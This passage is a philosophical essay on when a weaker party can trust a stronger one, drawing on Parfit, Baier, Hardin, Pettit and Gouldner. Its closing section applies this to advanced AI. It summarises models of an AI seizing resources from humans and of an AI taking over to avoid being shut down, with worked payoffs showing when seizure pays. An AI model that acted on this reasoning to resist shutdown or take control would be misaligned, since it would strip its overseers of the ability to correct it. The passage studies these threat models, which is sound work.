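Either principle would protect a weaker party better than the stronger party's calculation of advantage would. But neither gives the Foole a reason he would accept, because he can understand what fairness requires and still not care about it. The weaker party therefore needs evidence that the stronger one holds the principle, and cannot infer this from the stronger one's rationality.

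### The rescued king

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a driver whose car breaks down in a desert at night. A stranger stops, and the driver promises him a large reward for a ride home. The driver can't lie convincingly, and both know that once he is home he will have no self-interested reason to pay, so the stranger leaves him there. The driver would have been better off as someone who keeps such promises, even at a cost to himself.

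The case is now known as Parfit's hitchhiker. To see what power adds, suppose the stranded man is a deposed king who promises a ferryman 1,000 coins for helping him escape, to be paid once he is back on the throne. The crossing costs the ferryman 100 coins, and escaping is worth 100,000 to the king. The ferryman should agree if he thinks the chance of payment is above 10%.

The king gets nothing without the ferryman, so he only needs *p*/*q* to be above 100,000/99,000, or about 1.01. If the ferryman would believe an honest king 90% of the time, a dishonest king has to fool him more than 89% of the time to do as well. A desperate party therefore has an excellent reason to be someone who keeps promises, even if the other party is a poor judge of character.

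Once the king is back on his throne, the ferryman can't punish him, and paying would cost the king 1,000 coins and bring him nothing. Gauthier thought that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Parfit disagreed. In one of his examples, a robber threatens a man's family, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational so that the threats no longer influence him. It is rational for him to take the drug, but that doesn't make what he does afterwards rational.

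Parfit's objection is stronger when the agent is powerful, because such an agent can also benefit from a disposition to carry out threats. If everyone knows that a king will burn any village that refuses tribute, however much he loses by it, few villages will refuse. By Gauthier's reasoning, burning a village would then be rational even after the threat had failed. Critics see this as a reason to doubt that an act is rational just because it follows from a useful disposition. It also suggests that an agent who always does what it committed itself to do may be dangerous to a weaker party.

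Some decision theorists agree with Gauthier that the king should pay, because they think an agent should follow the policy it would have wanted before it knew how things would turn out. In exile, the king would have wanted to be a man who pays. If he reasons like this, the ferryman can rely on him to pay even without being able to punish him.

But such a king pays only because being that sort of man got him across the river. If the ferryman would have carried anyone in trouble, the king's character made no difference, so this reasoning gives him no cause to pay. The same is true if the ferryman couldn't tell an honest king from a dishonest one, a difficulty that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise about promises from an advanced AI. The ferryman has a claim on this kind of king only if he judges character well enough to recognize a dishonest king and is willing to turn one away.

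In practice, the ferryman needs to know what the king will do after his restoration, and a king who can change his character may do so once honesty no longer helps him. A king who finds it hard to change is safer to rescue, provided his character was good to begin with.

### Treating the weak as one hopes to be treated

A stronger party may be the weaker one in some other relationship. The statistician I. J. Good proposed that we treat our inferiors as we would want our superiors to treat us. The Roman philosopher Seneca had given almost the same advice about slaves. As a moral rule, it doesn't depend on calculating one's own advantage, but some people have argued that self-interest supports it too. They argue that an agent that expects to meet a stronger one should spare the weak, because this makes the stronger agent more likely to spare it.

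How much more likely it has to be depends on the stakes. Let *c* be what the stronger party gives up by treating the weaker one fairly, *m* the chance that it will one day be at the mercy of a still stronger agent, and *V* what good treatment would then be worth. Let *a* be the chance of receiving that treatment if it has been fair itself, and *b* the chance if it hasn't. Fairness pays when

*mV*(*a* − *b*) > *c*

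In the starting case of the trust game, *c* is 15. If *V* is 300 and *m* is one half, *a* has to exceed *b* by more than 10 percentage points. If *m* is one in ten, the difference has to be more than 50 points, and if *m* is one in twenty-five, it would have to be more than 125 points, which is impossible.

A king who believes that God will judge him by how he treated his subjects may think that *V* is immense and that *a* − *b* is close to 1. If he is sincere, his subjects have good reason to rely on him. (Hobbes's Foole avoids this reasoning by denying that God exists.) A stronger human agent could have a similar effect by watching how others behaved and rewarding those who were fair. The rule would then be an ordinary case of reputation.

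The superrational version of the argument is more ambitious because it does not need an observer. Douglas Hofstadter called players "superrational" if they assume that equally rational players will reach the same conclusion as they do. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, such players rule out the outcomes in which only one cooperates. They then cooperate, because mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. On this argument, if agents at every level of power reason alike, an agent that decides to spare weaker agents can infer that stronger ones will decide to spare it.

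Causal decision theorists reject this inference because they judge a choice by its effects, and sparing a weaker party has no effect on a stronger agent that never hears of it. The choice may be evidence of what the stronger agent will do, but it does not influence it, just as wet umbrellas are evidence of rain but do not cause it. Evidential decision theorists are more sympathetic, since they think agents should take account of what their choices indicate. Even for them, *a* and *b* must differ at the time of the decision. If the agent already knows how the stronger one will behave, its own choice gives it no further evidence.

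The correlation may also be weak, because agents at different levels of power do not face the same problem, as two players in a prisoner's dilemma do. Suppose that everyone knows who is strongest. The strongest agent has nobody to fear, so *m* is zero and it has no such reason to be kind. The second strongest can work that out, so it expects no mercy in return for its own, and the reasoning continues down to the weakest agent by backward induction again, this time over ranks instead of rounds.

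Defenders answer that no agent can be sure it is the strongest, because a stronger one may be out of sight or may not have appeared yet. This doubt stops the argument from unravelling at the strongest agent, just as a small doubt about a party's type preserved its reputation. But the agent's estimate of the chance of meeting a stronger one has to be high enough to outweigh what it would gain by exploiting the weak. In the numerical example, an agent that put that chance at 4% would exploit the weak even if the correlation were perfect.

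A harder problem is deciding whom the rule protects. An agent could spare everyone above a certain level of ability and exploit everyone below it. If stronger agents used the same cut-off, they would spare this agent, and it would have given up nothing to spare the weakest. Defenders reply that a stronger agent could set its cut-off just above the first agent, so the only safe rule has no cut-off. That would be convincing if one agent's choice of cut-off settled another's, but each may find a different cut-off natural, such as the ability to speak or to make agreements. Most people would hope for mercy from a more powerful species, yet most eat meat, which suggests that agents can want the protection of Good's rule without extending it to weaker ones.

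Sparing the weak may also put an agent at a disadvantage against ruthless rivals. Suppose that of two equal powers, one exploits everyone it can and grows by 10% a year, while the other keeps faith with the weak and grows by 9%. After 50 years, the first is about 58% larger. Defenders of keeping faith expect agents that do so to recognise and help one another, which could more than make up the difference. If they do, a stronger party has a good reason to keep faith with the weak, but it is the same reason Hobbes gave in his reply to the Foole, that nobody is strong enough to do without allies.

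## When reliance on a stronger party is trust, and when it is domination

An agent that spares the weak because it may one day need allies gives them a reason to rely on it. Many philosophers would hesitate to call that reliance trust, because the agent's motive has little to do with the people it spares. Others would object that the weak are in a bad position no matter how well the agent treats them, because it could change its mind at any time.

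### Letting someone else decide

Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) describes trust as letting other people look after something we value, with some freedom to decide how. We can't look after everything ourselves, and anyone close enough to care for something is usually close enough to damage it. She thinks we merely rely on people when we count on their habits or fears, and trust them when we count on their goodwill. Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock, so if he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed but not let down.

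Trust is useful because the trusted person is free to decide what to do, but that freedom also makes trust dangerous. A patient would need a surgeon's knowledge to tell her surgeon exactly what to do, so she leaves the decisions to him. She then may not be able to tell an honest mistake from negligence or malice, and he can keep her trust by passing off either one as an honest mistake. So according to Baier, the special risk in trusting is harm that the truster has not yet noticed.

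Repeated dealings protect poorly against such harm, because the threat of losing a partner deters only abuses that the partner is likely to notice.

Goodwill does not guarantee that someone will do what we trusted them to do. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. She also imagines a stranger who seizes her from behind in a library to teach her to be more careful. Both may mean well, but they take charge of something that nobody entrusted to them. A powerful benefactor can overstep much further because fewer people can stop him.

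### Contracts between unequal parties

Baier complains that modern moral philosophers treat contracts as the model for trust. Most of them were men who had few adult dealings with women, and she thinks they wrote mainly about strangers of roughly equal power. A contract states what each side must do and what penalty it faces if it doesn't. This lets suspicious strangers do business at little risk, but only if each can enforce the terms. For much of history, wives, servants and slaves could not. A woman whose property and work became her husband's when they married also had little of her own to promise in a contract.

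Contracts also leave out most of what we count on. When Baier lets a plumber into her basement, she trusts him not to plant explosives there, even though neither of them would think to put this in writing and planting them would not be a breach of contract.

Baier's complaint is fair to Gauthier, who placed people with nothing to offer outside the morality he was defending. It is less fair to later work on repeated games, much of which deals with unequal partners. Unequal parties also commonly make contracts. Baier mentions research on franchising, in which a trademark's owner is usually much stronger than the shopkeepers who use it. The contracts are long and vague, and the owner seldom ends one because it gains by keeping the shopkeepers' trust. Baier regards franchising as an exception that shows how little trust an ordinary contract involves.

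A weaker party may still prefer an ordinary contract. A tenant with a clear lease and access to a court is safer than one who has only a friendly landlord, and Baier doesn't deny this. She argues that a contract reduces the risk by limiting what we can hope for, and we could not bring up a child or keep a friend on those terms.

### What an infant can count on

An infant cannot make an agreement, judge its parents' performance, punish them or leave. Baier thinks infants must start life with some trust, because a newborn that refused milk for fear of poison would not survive. This trust doesn't have to be earned, and it lasts until something destroys it.

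An older child can have good reasons to trust her parents. Many things that are good for her, such as her health, are also good for her parents. If they love her, they would hurt themselves by harming her. Even a child who feels less loved than her sister may know that her parents want her to do well, out of pride or because they want to carry on the family name.

Baier denies that parents' duty to care for their children depends on the help they may hope for in old age. If a father learned that he or his child would die within ten years, he would owe the child the same care as before. In strategic reciprocity, by contrast, a known end to the relationship can ruin cooperation from the start. So a child's trust in a parent, the most familiar case of well-founded trust in someone far more powerful, does not depend on reciprocity.

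A child's trust in its parents depends on the child being able to affect them. The parents are vulnerable to the child's power, which is tiny at first but grows every year. Baier contrasts them with God, whom believers may be able to offend but cannot injure. Trust in God is also total, since nothing a believer cares about can thrive against God's will. Baier therefore expects to learn little about trusting human beings from theologians' writing on faith.

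The comparison with infants has limits, because an infant does not decide whether to rely on anyone. An adult can't simply choose to trust, and Baier thinks the proper answer to "Trust me!" is usually to ask why. But an adult can look for a good that both sides already share. A landlord who lives on the ground floor of his own building wants the roof to be sound for his own sake, so the tenant upstairs can count on him to have it repaired even if she has never done him a favour.

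### Whether trust survives being understood

Baier also proposes judging whether a trust relationship is morally decent by whether it would survive each party knowing what the other relies on. She imagines an old-fashioned marriage in which the husband controls the money and entrusts the children to his wife. If he counts on her fear of poverty to keep her dutiful and she realises this, she has a reason to use whatever freedom he gives her to escape his control. If she is deceiving him and counts on his being too dull to notice, he will become harder to fool once he finds out. But if each relies on the other's love for the children, they can both know it without any damage, and knowing it may even strengthen that love.

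Her test is whether what each side relies on in the other would weaken if the other knew about it. In her example the stronger party trusts the weaker one, but we can also apply the test when a weaker party relies on a stronger one.

The merchants who relied on a ruler's fear of an embargo needed him to know about the threat, since it could not deter him otherwise. But that knowledge also gave him a reason to escape the threat, for instance by offering one town special privileges to keep trading. By Baier's test, the merchants' reliance was not decent trust, although it may have been wise while the threat lasted. Baier does accept fear as legitimate in some relationships. For example, we expect fear of punishment to deter some of our fellow citizens from crime, and we would worry if they lacked it.

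Need gives a less definite result, because it passes the test only if the stronger party is content to go on needing the weaker one. An engineer may rely on her employer because nobody else understands the company's software, but if he realises what she is counting on, he may have someone else trained. Two business partners who need each other, and have no wish to change that, can discuss it openly without risk.

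Goodwill usually survives the discovery that someone is relying on it. A doctor who learns that a patient is counting on her professional pride may take more care. But Baier warns that one-sided generosity sometimes stops when the giver discovers that others depend on it. A rich patron may enjoy helping a young painter until he learns that she has already spent the money she expects from him next year.

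The test assumes that people have a normal amount of pride. If a servant has come to believe that she deserves no better, she may be untroubled to learn that her master relies on her servility, and Baier admits that horrendous relationships could then pass the test. Emerson's point that weaker parties may adjust their values to their position suggests that such cases are not rare. Baier also worries that the test assesses relationships one at a time and hardly applies to brief encounters.

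She also thinks that examining healthy trust can destroy it, so she would apply the test only where some distrust already exists. That advice is risky for weaker parties. In *Trust*, Baier (1991) describes firms that exploit their workers in a cosy family atmosphere, and observes that friendly exploitation can go unnoticed for a long time. Those workers feel no distrust, so they would never apply the test. Schilke and colleagues found that having little power seems to make people think better of those they depend on, so a weaker party should probably examine its trust even when it feels no need to.

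### Hardin's case for interest

Hardin, who based trust on the other party's interest in the relationship, has a good answer to Baier. Interests are easier to check than goodwill, which is hard to see and easy to fake. A supplier, for example, can find out how much of a customer's business depends on its parts and how long the customer would take to replace them. We can also use the other party's interests to judge what to trust it with and when to stop. Many of Baier's own cases fit Hardin's account, including the parents who want their family name carried on.

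Baier's and Hardin's accounts differ most over harm that nobody notices. A dentist who wants his patients to come back has a good reason not to hurt them, but much less reason to avoid drilling healthy teeth, because few patients could tell that a filling was unnecessary. Wanting to keep their business gives him a reason only to avoid being caught. For Baier, a trustworthy person does not keep checking what he could get away with. Hardin could reply that a dentist who took his patients' interests into account would not drill healthy teeth either. But then the patients need evidence that he cares about more than their business, which is as hard to get as evidence of goodwill.

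Hardin's account leaves little room for trust when the stronger party can do without the weaker one, and Farrell's argument about impunity starts from this point. In *Cooperation Without Trust?*, Cook, Hardin and Levi treat large differences in power as a common obstacle to trust. Hardin regarded distrust as a judgement that may be correct, and he did not think the weaker party should try to overcome this obstacle by being more trusting. In his essay *Liberal Distrust*, he traced liberal government to a well-founded suspicion of people who hold power.

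He also thought that it takes less knowledge to distrust someone than to trust them. Knowing that an official gains when I lose may be enough for me to distrust him, but to trust him I would need to know that he has some reason to take my interests into account. Most citizens don't know this about the officials who affect their lives, so citizens hardly ever know enough to trust a government, though they often have good reason to distrust it. Courts and elections are useful because they let people rely on officials without trusting them.

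Baier partly agrees. She writes that women, workers and former slaves have reason to value watchful distrust. She adds that in a thoroughly unjust society, some people may be wise to entrust nothing to those whose interests oppose their own, and that with certain enemies it may be safer to fight to the death than to surrender.

Hardin also recognised that distrust has a drawback. Mistaken distrust can last indefinitely, as it did among the employers who offered low wages from the start. A small trial helps if the weaker party can withstand losing what it stakes, but it gives little evidence of how the stronger party will behave when there is more to take.

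### Whether the strong want the good opinion of the weak

Philip Pettit argues in *The Cunning of Trust* (1995), and again in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet* (2004), that trust can sometimes create the trustworthiness it needs. Suppose a traveller at a station openly leaves her bag with a stranger. This shows him, and anyone watching, that she thinks he is honest. Most people want others to think well of them, and he would lose her good opinion and the onlookers' respect if he walked off with the bag. He now has a reason to be honest that he didn't have before, even if he isn't especially virtuous.

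A display of trust can make reliance rational when it would not otherwise have been. In the starting case of the trust game, where the threshold is two in three, a display that raised the chance of fair treatment from 60% to 70% would be enough. The weaker party should then rely on the stronger party and make sure the stronger party knows about this reliance.

This probably would not pass Baier's test. If the stranger discovers that the traveller was counting on his vanity, he will see that she never had a high opinion of him, and he then has nothing to lose by taking the bag. The method works better if she really thinks he is probably honest.

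Much depends on whose opinion the stronger party values. Suppose a landlord could gain 15 by cheating a tenant, and he values the tenant's good opinion at 1 and each friend's at 5. The tenant's trust alone will not stop him, but he will be deterred if three of his friends would also hear of the betrayal and think less of him, because he would then lose 16. If his friends cheat their own tenants and see nothing wrong with it, he would lose only the tenant's good opinion.

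A stronger party may want the approval of the weak for practical reasons. Peter Blau's *Exchange and Power in Social Life* (1964) describes how people judge whether power is used fairly. Their approval can make a leader's authority legitimate, and their disapproval can grow into opposition. A leader who cares about this has a reason to be fair, but that reason depends on his need for their cooperation.

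Some powerful people also enjoy admiration for its own sake. *On the Feasibility of Power and Status Ranking in Traditional Setups* (Platteau and Sekeris, 2006) models gifts that bring the giver pride and the recipient shame. Such an exchange is possible only if the giver cares more about esteem than the recipient does about shame. Suppose a rich man gives a neighbour 10. If his pride is worth 12 to him and the shame is as bad for the neighbour as losing 8, each is better off by 2. If the shame is as bad as losing 14, the neighbour would need a gift of at least 14, but the rich man would give at most 12. The poor neighbour can offer something the rich man wants, but only by accepting a lower rank.

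Power also makes admiration less informative. A master learns little from the praise of a servant who would lose her job for saying anything else. To learn whether he deserves esteem, he has to ask people who can safely tell him he doesn't. The desire for esteem is therefore least likely to protect the people who depend on him most, unless people whose judgement he respects are watching.

### The kindly master

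Pettit is better known for a contrasting argument, that living at the mercy of a stronger party is an evil even if that party is completely reliable. In an interview with Persuasion, he explains that the ancient Romans thought having a master was what made a person unfree, and their example was a slave whose master was kind and gentle. Such a slave may do much as he pleases all his life, but only because his master lets him.

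Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives a modern case. An employer can fire an employee for speaking out about politics, but at election time he lets her say what she likes. She is still speaking with his permission. In Pettit's terms he dominates her, because he can interfere in her choices at will, or nearly so. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it and deceiving her about it. Domination becomes seriously objectionable when it affects what he calls the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs.

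Pettit thinks the employee has reason to object even if her employer will almost certainly never fire her, because her freedom to speak still depends on what he wants. She should worry less as the danger of being fired becomes smaller, but this second objection remains just as strong. He asks whether people can look one another in the eye without having reason to fear or defer to the other's power. An employee with a kind employer still has reason to defer to him, for example by laughing at his jokes.

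If Pettit is right, then a high probability of good treatment can justify relying on a stronger party without making the relationship acceptable. Combining Baier's account of trust with his account of domination gives four possibilities:

| Case | Does the stronger party act from goodwill? | Can it interfere at will? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kindly slave-owner | Yes | Yes | Possibly trust, but also domination |
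| A caring surgeon whom patients can sue or leave | Yes | No | Trust without domination |
| An owner who spares a slave because a new one would be expensive | No | Yes | Reliance under domination |
| A landlord who keeps to the lease because the tenant could sue | No | No | Reliance without trust or domination |

A surgeon has a great deal of discretion during an operation, but this is not domination if someone else can hold her to account for how she uses it. In *Freedom as Antipower*, Pettit (1996) proposes protecting the weak by law, regulating what the strong may do with their resources, and giving the weak resources of their own, none of which requires the strong to become kinder.

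Unlike Pettit, the philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the slave's real complaint is that he ranks below another person. In Kolodny's view, this happens only if the master uses his power or approves of having it, or the slave submits to it. Kolodny also thinks that inequalities of power matter less when they are brief, easy to escape or limited to one part of life. This fits many ordinary judgements, since few people would say that a ferry captain degrades his passengers by commanding them for an hour. But someone can be at another's mercy without knowing it, and so without feeling inferior or submitting. Pettit's account explains better why she would be alarmed to find out.

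Kolodny and Thomas Simpson also object that Pettit's definition counts too much as domination. Your neighbours could do whatever they liked to you if they all joined together. So if the mere ability to interfere is enough, everybody is dominated all the time and no law can prevent it. Pettit replies that your neighbours might become an agent with power over you but are not one yet. It would be different if you walked into a café full of hostile racists who all knew that the others would back them up.

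The reply explains why the slave is worse off than most of us, because his master already has the power and knows it. But it also means that your freedom depends partly on your neighbours not realising what they could do together, and Kolodny points out that they may well realise it. You would then have to rely on their unwillingness to use that power. So laws can reduce our dependence on other people's character but probably cannot end it.

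In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Dorothea Gädeke argues that Pettit's definition of domination is so broad that it misses the social reality of domination. Under that definition, a mugger who meets someone in an empty park dominates her because he can interfere with her at will, and Pettit accepts this. A master, unlike the mugger, has his power because of his position in society, and it lasts beyond a single encounter. The distinction is useful to a weaker party, who can avoid the park but may have to deal with landlords or employers for life.

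### How a norm of reciprocity restrains and disguises

Pettit thinks that social norms, or the prospect of being snubbed, may be enough to stop the rich from using some of their power, even without a legal check. Reciprocity may be such a norm. In *The Norm of Reciprocity*, the sociologist Alvin Gouldner (1960) suggested that almost every moral code requires people to help those who have helped them and not to injure them. If so, someone who does the first favour can realistically expect one in return, and so has less reason to hesitate.

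Gouldner thought that the norm of reciprocity could restrain the powerful in particular. They can often take what they want and give nothing back, but if they have absorbed the norm, they feel obliged to give something in return. He argued that this protects them from the temptations of their position, since exploitation could eventually destroy the social order that makes them powerful.

Gouldner also saw that power can replace reciprocity. An arrangement may last because one side can compel the other to continue. Sociologists of his time tended to assume instead that a lasting arrangement must benefit everyone involved, or some of them would have withdrawn. He also warned against confusing reciprocity with complementarity, which means only that one person's right is another person's duty. A lord's right to a serf's labour and the serf's duty to supply it are complementary, but the relationship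 is reciprocal only if the lord owes the serf something too.

The norm of reciprocity can hide exploitation, because it does not specify how much return is fair. Olson's ruler, in the earlier example, took 25 in tax and spent 5 on keeping the peace, and he could have called this protection in return for taxes. Favours can also put the weaker party in debt, and Blau describes how one-sided giving produces power. A villager who can't repay a rich neighbour's loans in money may repay them with obedience, and both may think of this as gratitude.

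Some evidence suggests that the norm of reciprocity is weaker inside organisations, which are often the stronger party. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) describes five studies by Peter Belmi and Jeffrey Pfeffer and reports that people feel less obliged to return favours at work than in private life. Pfeffer adds that employers regularly break promises of pensions and health care for retired staff. Retired staff have already done their part and have little left to withhold, so they are the kind of people the norm is supposed to protect.

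Gouldner accepted that the norm of reciprocity cannot apply with full force to children, the old or the ill. In a later essay he argued that a society also needs a norm of beneficence, which requires people to help others because they need it, whatever those others have done for them or could do in return. A sick stranger who asks for shelter has given her host nothing to repay, so she has to hope that he accepts the norm of beneficence.

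## Advanced AI as the stronger party

An artificial superintelligence (ASI), a computer system far more capable than any human, might never need anything from the people who depended on it, whereas a host who takes in a sick stranger may one day need shelter himself. Researchers disagree about whether humans could rely on an ASI to give them anything in return for what it took. Much of the disagreement is about whether human work would still be worth something to it.

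### An ASI that wants zinc

The most optimistic answer comes from an economist. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines an ASI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants only to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which humans own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson then removes humanity's protections one at a time:

| What humans can do | ASI's payoffs, best first | When the ASI holds back | What humans then get |
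|---|---|---|---|
| Punish theft | *S* > *E* > −*P* | Punishing costs humans less than the theft | Trade |
| Move to a rival ASI | *S* > *T* > *s* > *E* | δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T* | Limited theft |
| Produce less after a seizure | *S* > *T* > *s* > *E* | δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T* | Taxation |
| Produce only when paid in advance | *S* > *E* > *I* > *s* | β ≥ *I*/*E* | Trade |

Here *S* is what the ASI gets by stealing everything now, *E* is what it gets by trading, and *P* is the penalty for theft. *T* is what it takes in each round when it limits itself, and *s* is what it can take once humans have little left to steal. *I* is what it gets by leaving humans alone. Both δ and β are discount factors.

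In the first case, humans can still recover the zinc and punish the ASI, perhaps by limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. Suppose punishment costs humans 6. They will punish a theft that costs them 10, so the ASI does better to buy, but they will let a theft of 5 pass, so the ASI steals. Thompson compares this to the crime societies tolerate because stopping all of it would cost too much. But an ASI could take a great deal through repeated thefts of 5, unless humans were willing to punish the early ones at a loss to deter the rest.

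In the second case, nobody can punish the ASI, but it has equally strong rivals, each controlling its own area. If it takes everything, humans move part of their production to a rival and never bring it back. The ASI can instead "skim", taking little enough that they stay. By the usual condition for cooperation in repeated dealings, skimming is at least as good as stealing everything when

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

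If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 10, the ASI holds back when δ is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. This works only if humans can actually leave, which requires that the rivals not collude and that people can take their productive capacity with them. That is hard if the capacity is a fixed asset such as a zinc mine.

The third case has a single ASI and no exit. It follows Olson's account of the bandit who settles down and taxes his subjects. The ASI's payoffs and its condition for holding back are the same as before, but its later takings now fall because people who have lost everything have less reason to work. Thompson calls the ASI's restraint taxation, which he defines as a kind of theft in which humans get nothing in return, whereas Olson's bandit at least kept the peace.

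Taxation is the good outcome in this case. The ASI never trades, however patient it is, because *E* is its lowest payoff. Thompson adds that it might limit itself further, for example by fixing its tax rate in advance, if this led people to produce more. He also argues that a patient ASI that enslaved people would give them food, healthcare and education if these increased what it could extract from them. That protects them only from cruelty that would leave the ASI worse off, so a slave too old to work would have no protection.

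In the last case, the ASI has only one chance to deal with humans and no stake in their future. Humans respond like the African villagers Leeson describes, producing only enough for themselves until a buyer pays in advance. If trade is worth 10 to the ASI and leaving humans alone is worth 8, the ASI will pay in advance when β is at least 0.8. It will never do so if it can get 10 elsewhere.

Thompson describes humans as worse off here than under taxation. Yet in his own payoffs they do best if the ASI is patient enough, because it has to buy what they make. This happens only because the model lets the ASI steal, trade or leave, but not stay and force people to work. The villagers' defence worked against caravans that moved on, but it would be much weaker against an ASI that could stand guard.

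### Whether human work would be worth keeping

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if humans cannot punish the ASI, they cannot leave, and the ASI is impatient. He expects an ASI to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But his inequality also assumes that *T* is larger than *s*, meaning the ASI gains more from people who keep working than from whatever remains after it has taken everything.

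Thompson argues that human work has value because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose the ASI can use an hour to produce either zinc worth 100 or engineering worth 10,000, and humans need 100 hours to make the same zinc. If humans make it, the ASI can spend that hour on engineering instead, so each human hour is worth up to 100 to it.

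The argument depends on the ASI's time being scarce. Suppose it can run another copy of itself for 50 an hour. The copy makes the zinc for 50, so an hour of human work is now worth at most 0.5. If the land, food and energy that support that hour would be worth 2 to the ASI in some other use, it gains by taking them. Comparative advantage shows that the ASI could gain by trading with humans who are there anyway, but not that it would gain by leaving them the resources they live on.

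In Thompson's formula, such an ASI would have a higher *s*, because it could put its own machines on the land it seized. If that raised *s* from 10 to 40 while *T* stayed at 30, no value of δ below 1 would satisfy the condition. The more patient the ASI, the stronger its reason to seize everything would then be, because it would care more about getting 40 instead of 30 in every later round.

Advanced AIs may also find other AIs to be better partners than humans. The AI Safety Book, an online textbook, notes that humans may take much longer than AIs to return a favour. To an AI that discounts the future by 1% a day, a favour returned by a human after 100 days is worth only about 37% as much as the same favour returned at once by another AI. Advanced AIs that value reciprocity could therefore cooperate with one another and neglect humans.

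Thompson briefly considers an ASI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for instance by polluting. He suggests that humans could bribe it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to bribe it. But however desperate humans became, an ASI that was indifferent to everything they owned would have no reason to accept.

### How patience can work against humans

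Even if human work remains valuable, a patient AI may have a reason to seize control while humans can still switch it off. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns a reward *r* in every period but faces a probability *p* of being permanently shut down in each. It can end that danger by taking over at a cost *C*. With discount factor γ, taking over is better when

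γ*r*/(1 − γ) − *C* > *r*/(1 − γ(1 − *p*))

The left side is the value of earning the reward safely from the next period on, and the right side is the value of continuing under human control. Let *r* be 1 and *p* be 1%. At γ = 0.9, taking over leaves the AI worse off even if it loses nothing beyond the one period's reward it gives up to do so. At γ = 0.99, taking over leaves it better off if its further losses are less than about 49 periods' reward.

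Saklakov also argues that if the AI loses nothing by fighting, no stable peace is possible, because humans who foresee this will try to shut it down first. The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that the AI earns as much afterwards as before. It therefore leaves out the value of people who are willing to work, which Thompson relies on.

We can put the two models together. Suppose an AI gets 30 a round by holding back, but faces a 1% chance of shutdown after each round. If it seizes everything, it gets 100 at once and 10 in every later round, with no danger of shutdown:

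| Discount factor | Value of holding back | Value of seizing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59 | 110 |
| 0.99 | 1,508 | 1,090 |
| 0.999 | 2,730 | 10,090 |

An impatient AI seizes everything for the immediate gain, while a moderately patient one holds back, as Thompson predicts. A very patient AI also seizes everything, because even a small chance of shutdown in each round will almost certainly end its income eventually. An AI that humans can still punish, Thompson's first case, therefore has a reason to become an ASI beyond human control, his third case. This reasoning does not apply to an AI that already is one.

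### Replacing one fight with many trades

That reason would be weaker if the AI did not expect humans to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs legal rights to achieve this. They consider systems of roughly human ability, which might win or lose a fight with humanity, and exclude systems powerful enough to need nothing from humans.

At present an AI system is its owner's property, and the owner may delete or retrain it. An AI with goals of its own therefore has reason to resist, and humans have reason to act before it can. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with these payoffs:

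| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans can attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it, among other ways. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would not change this, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

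A right not to be deleted could give both humans and an AI a reason not to fight, but only if there is enough to divide between them. Suppose that humans respect the right but still make the AI work for them, and that the two sides divide the 5,000 that a one-sided attack would bring. If the AI gets 1,500 for obeying and humans get 3,500, both prefer this arrangement, because the AI would get only 1,000 by fighting and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone. If a one-sided attack brought 3,999 instead, no division would work, because humans would need more than 3,000 and the AI more than 1,000. The promise to respect the right is also hard to believe, since everything humans give the AI comes at their own expense.

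Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because the courts might not survive an attack to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in return for a new vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades give each side 5,001, more than it would gain by attacking.

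That calculation doesn't discount the future. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just require more trades, but this is wrong if the discounting is heavy enough. An endless series of trades worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next. This reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994, and below that no number of trades is enough. A daily discount factor of about 0.55 would be enough if the two sides made a thousand trades a day, so the rights would have to produce a lot of trade quickly.

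Peace also remains only one of two possible outcomes. If humans expect the AI to attack, they still do better by attacking first, and so does the AI if it expects an attack from them. Let *V* be what each side gets from lasting trade, and *q* the chance that the other side keeps the peace. Trading brings *qV* on average, and attacking brings 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*). Trading is better when

*q* > 1,000/(*V* − 4,000)

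If *V* is 5,001, each side must be about 99.9% sure that the other won't attack. This threshold falls to 50% if *V* is 6,000 and to 10% if *V* is 14,000. The model also keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000 however much the two sides trade. If trade makes humans richer, there will be more to seize, and *V* will have to grow faster than the prize for the threshold to fall.

Later modelling varies the payoffs to reflect how much humans and AIs already depend on each other. In one version, an AI helps to run supply chains and power grids but could manage without humans. Peace is worth 3,500 to each side and a successful attack is worth 4,000 to the AI, so the AI still attacks. In another version, the AI relies heavily on people to maintain and expand its data centres. Peace is then worth 4,000 to each side, a successful attack is worth only 3,000 to the AI, and each side gets 500 if both attack.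 The AI now keeps the peace if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that humans will too. But if an AI could build its own repair robots, it would no longer rely so heavily on people, and the payoffs from the first version would apply.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also describes cooperation between humans and AIs as a game in which each side is willing to cooperate if it can count on the other to do so. It argues that AI development does not currently meet the conditions for such cooperation. Even developers cannot see what an AI's goals are, and AIs have no reason to believe that humans are looking after their welfare and no way to deal with humans who cheat.

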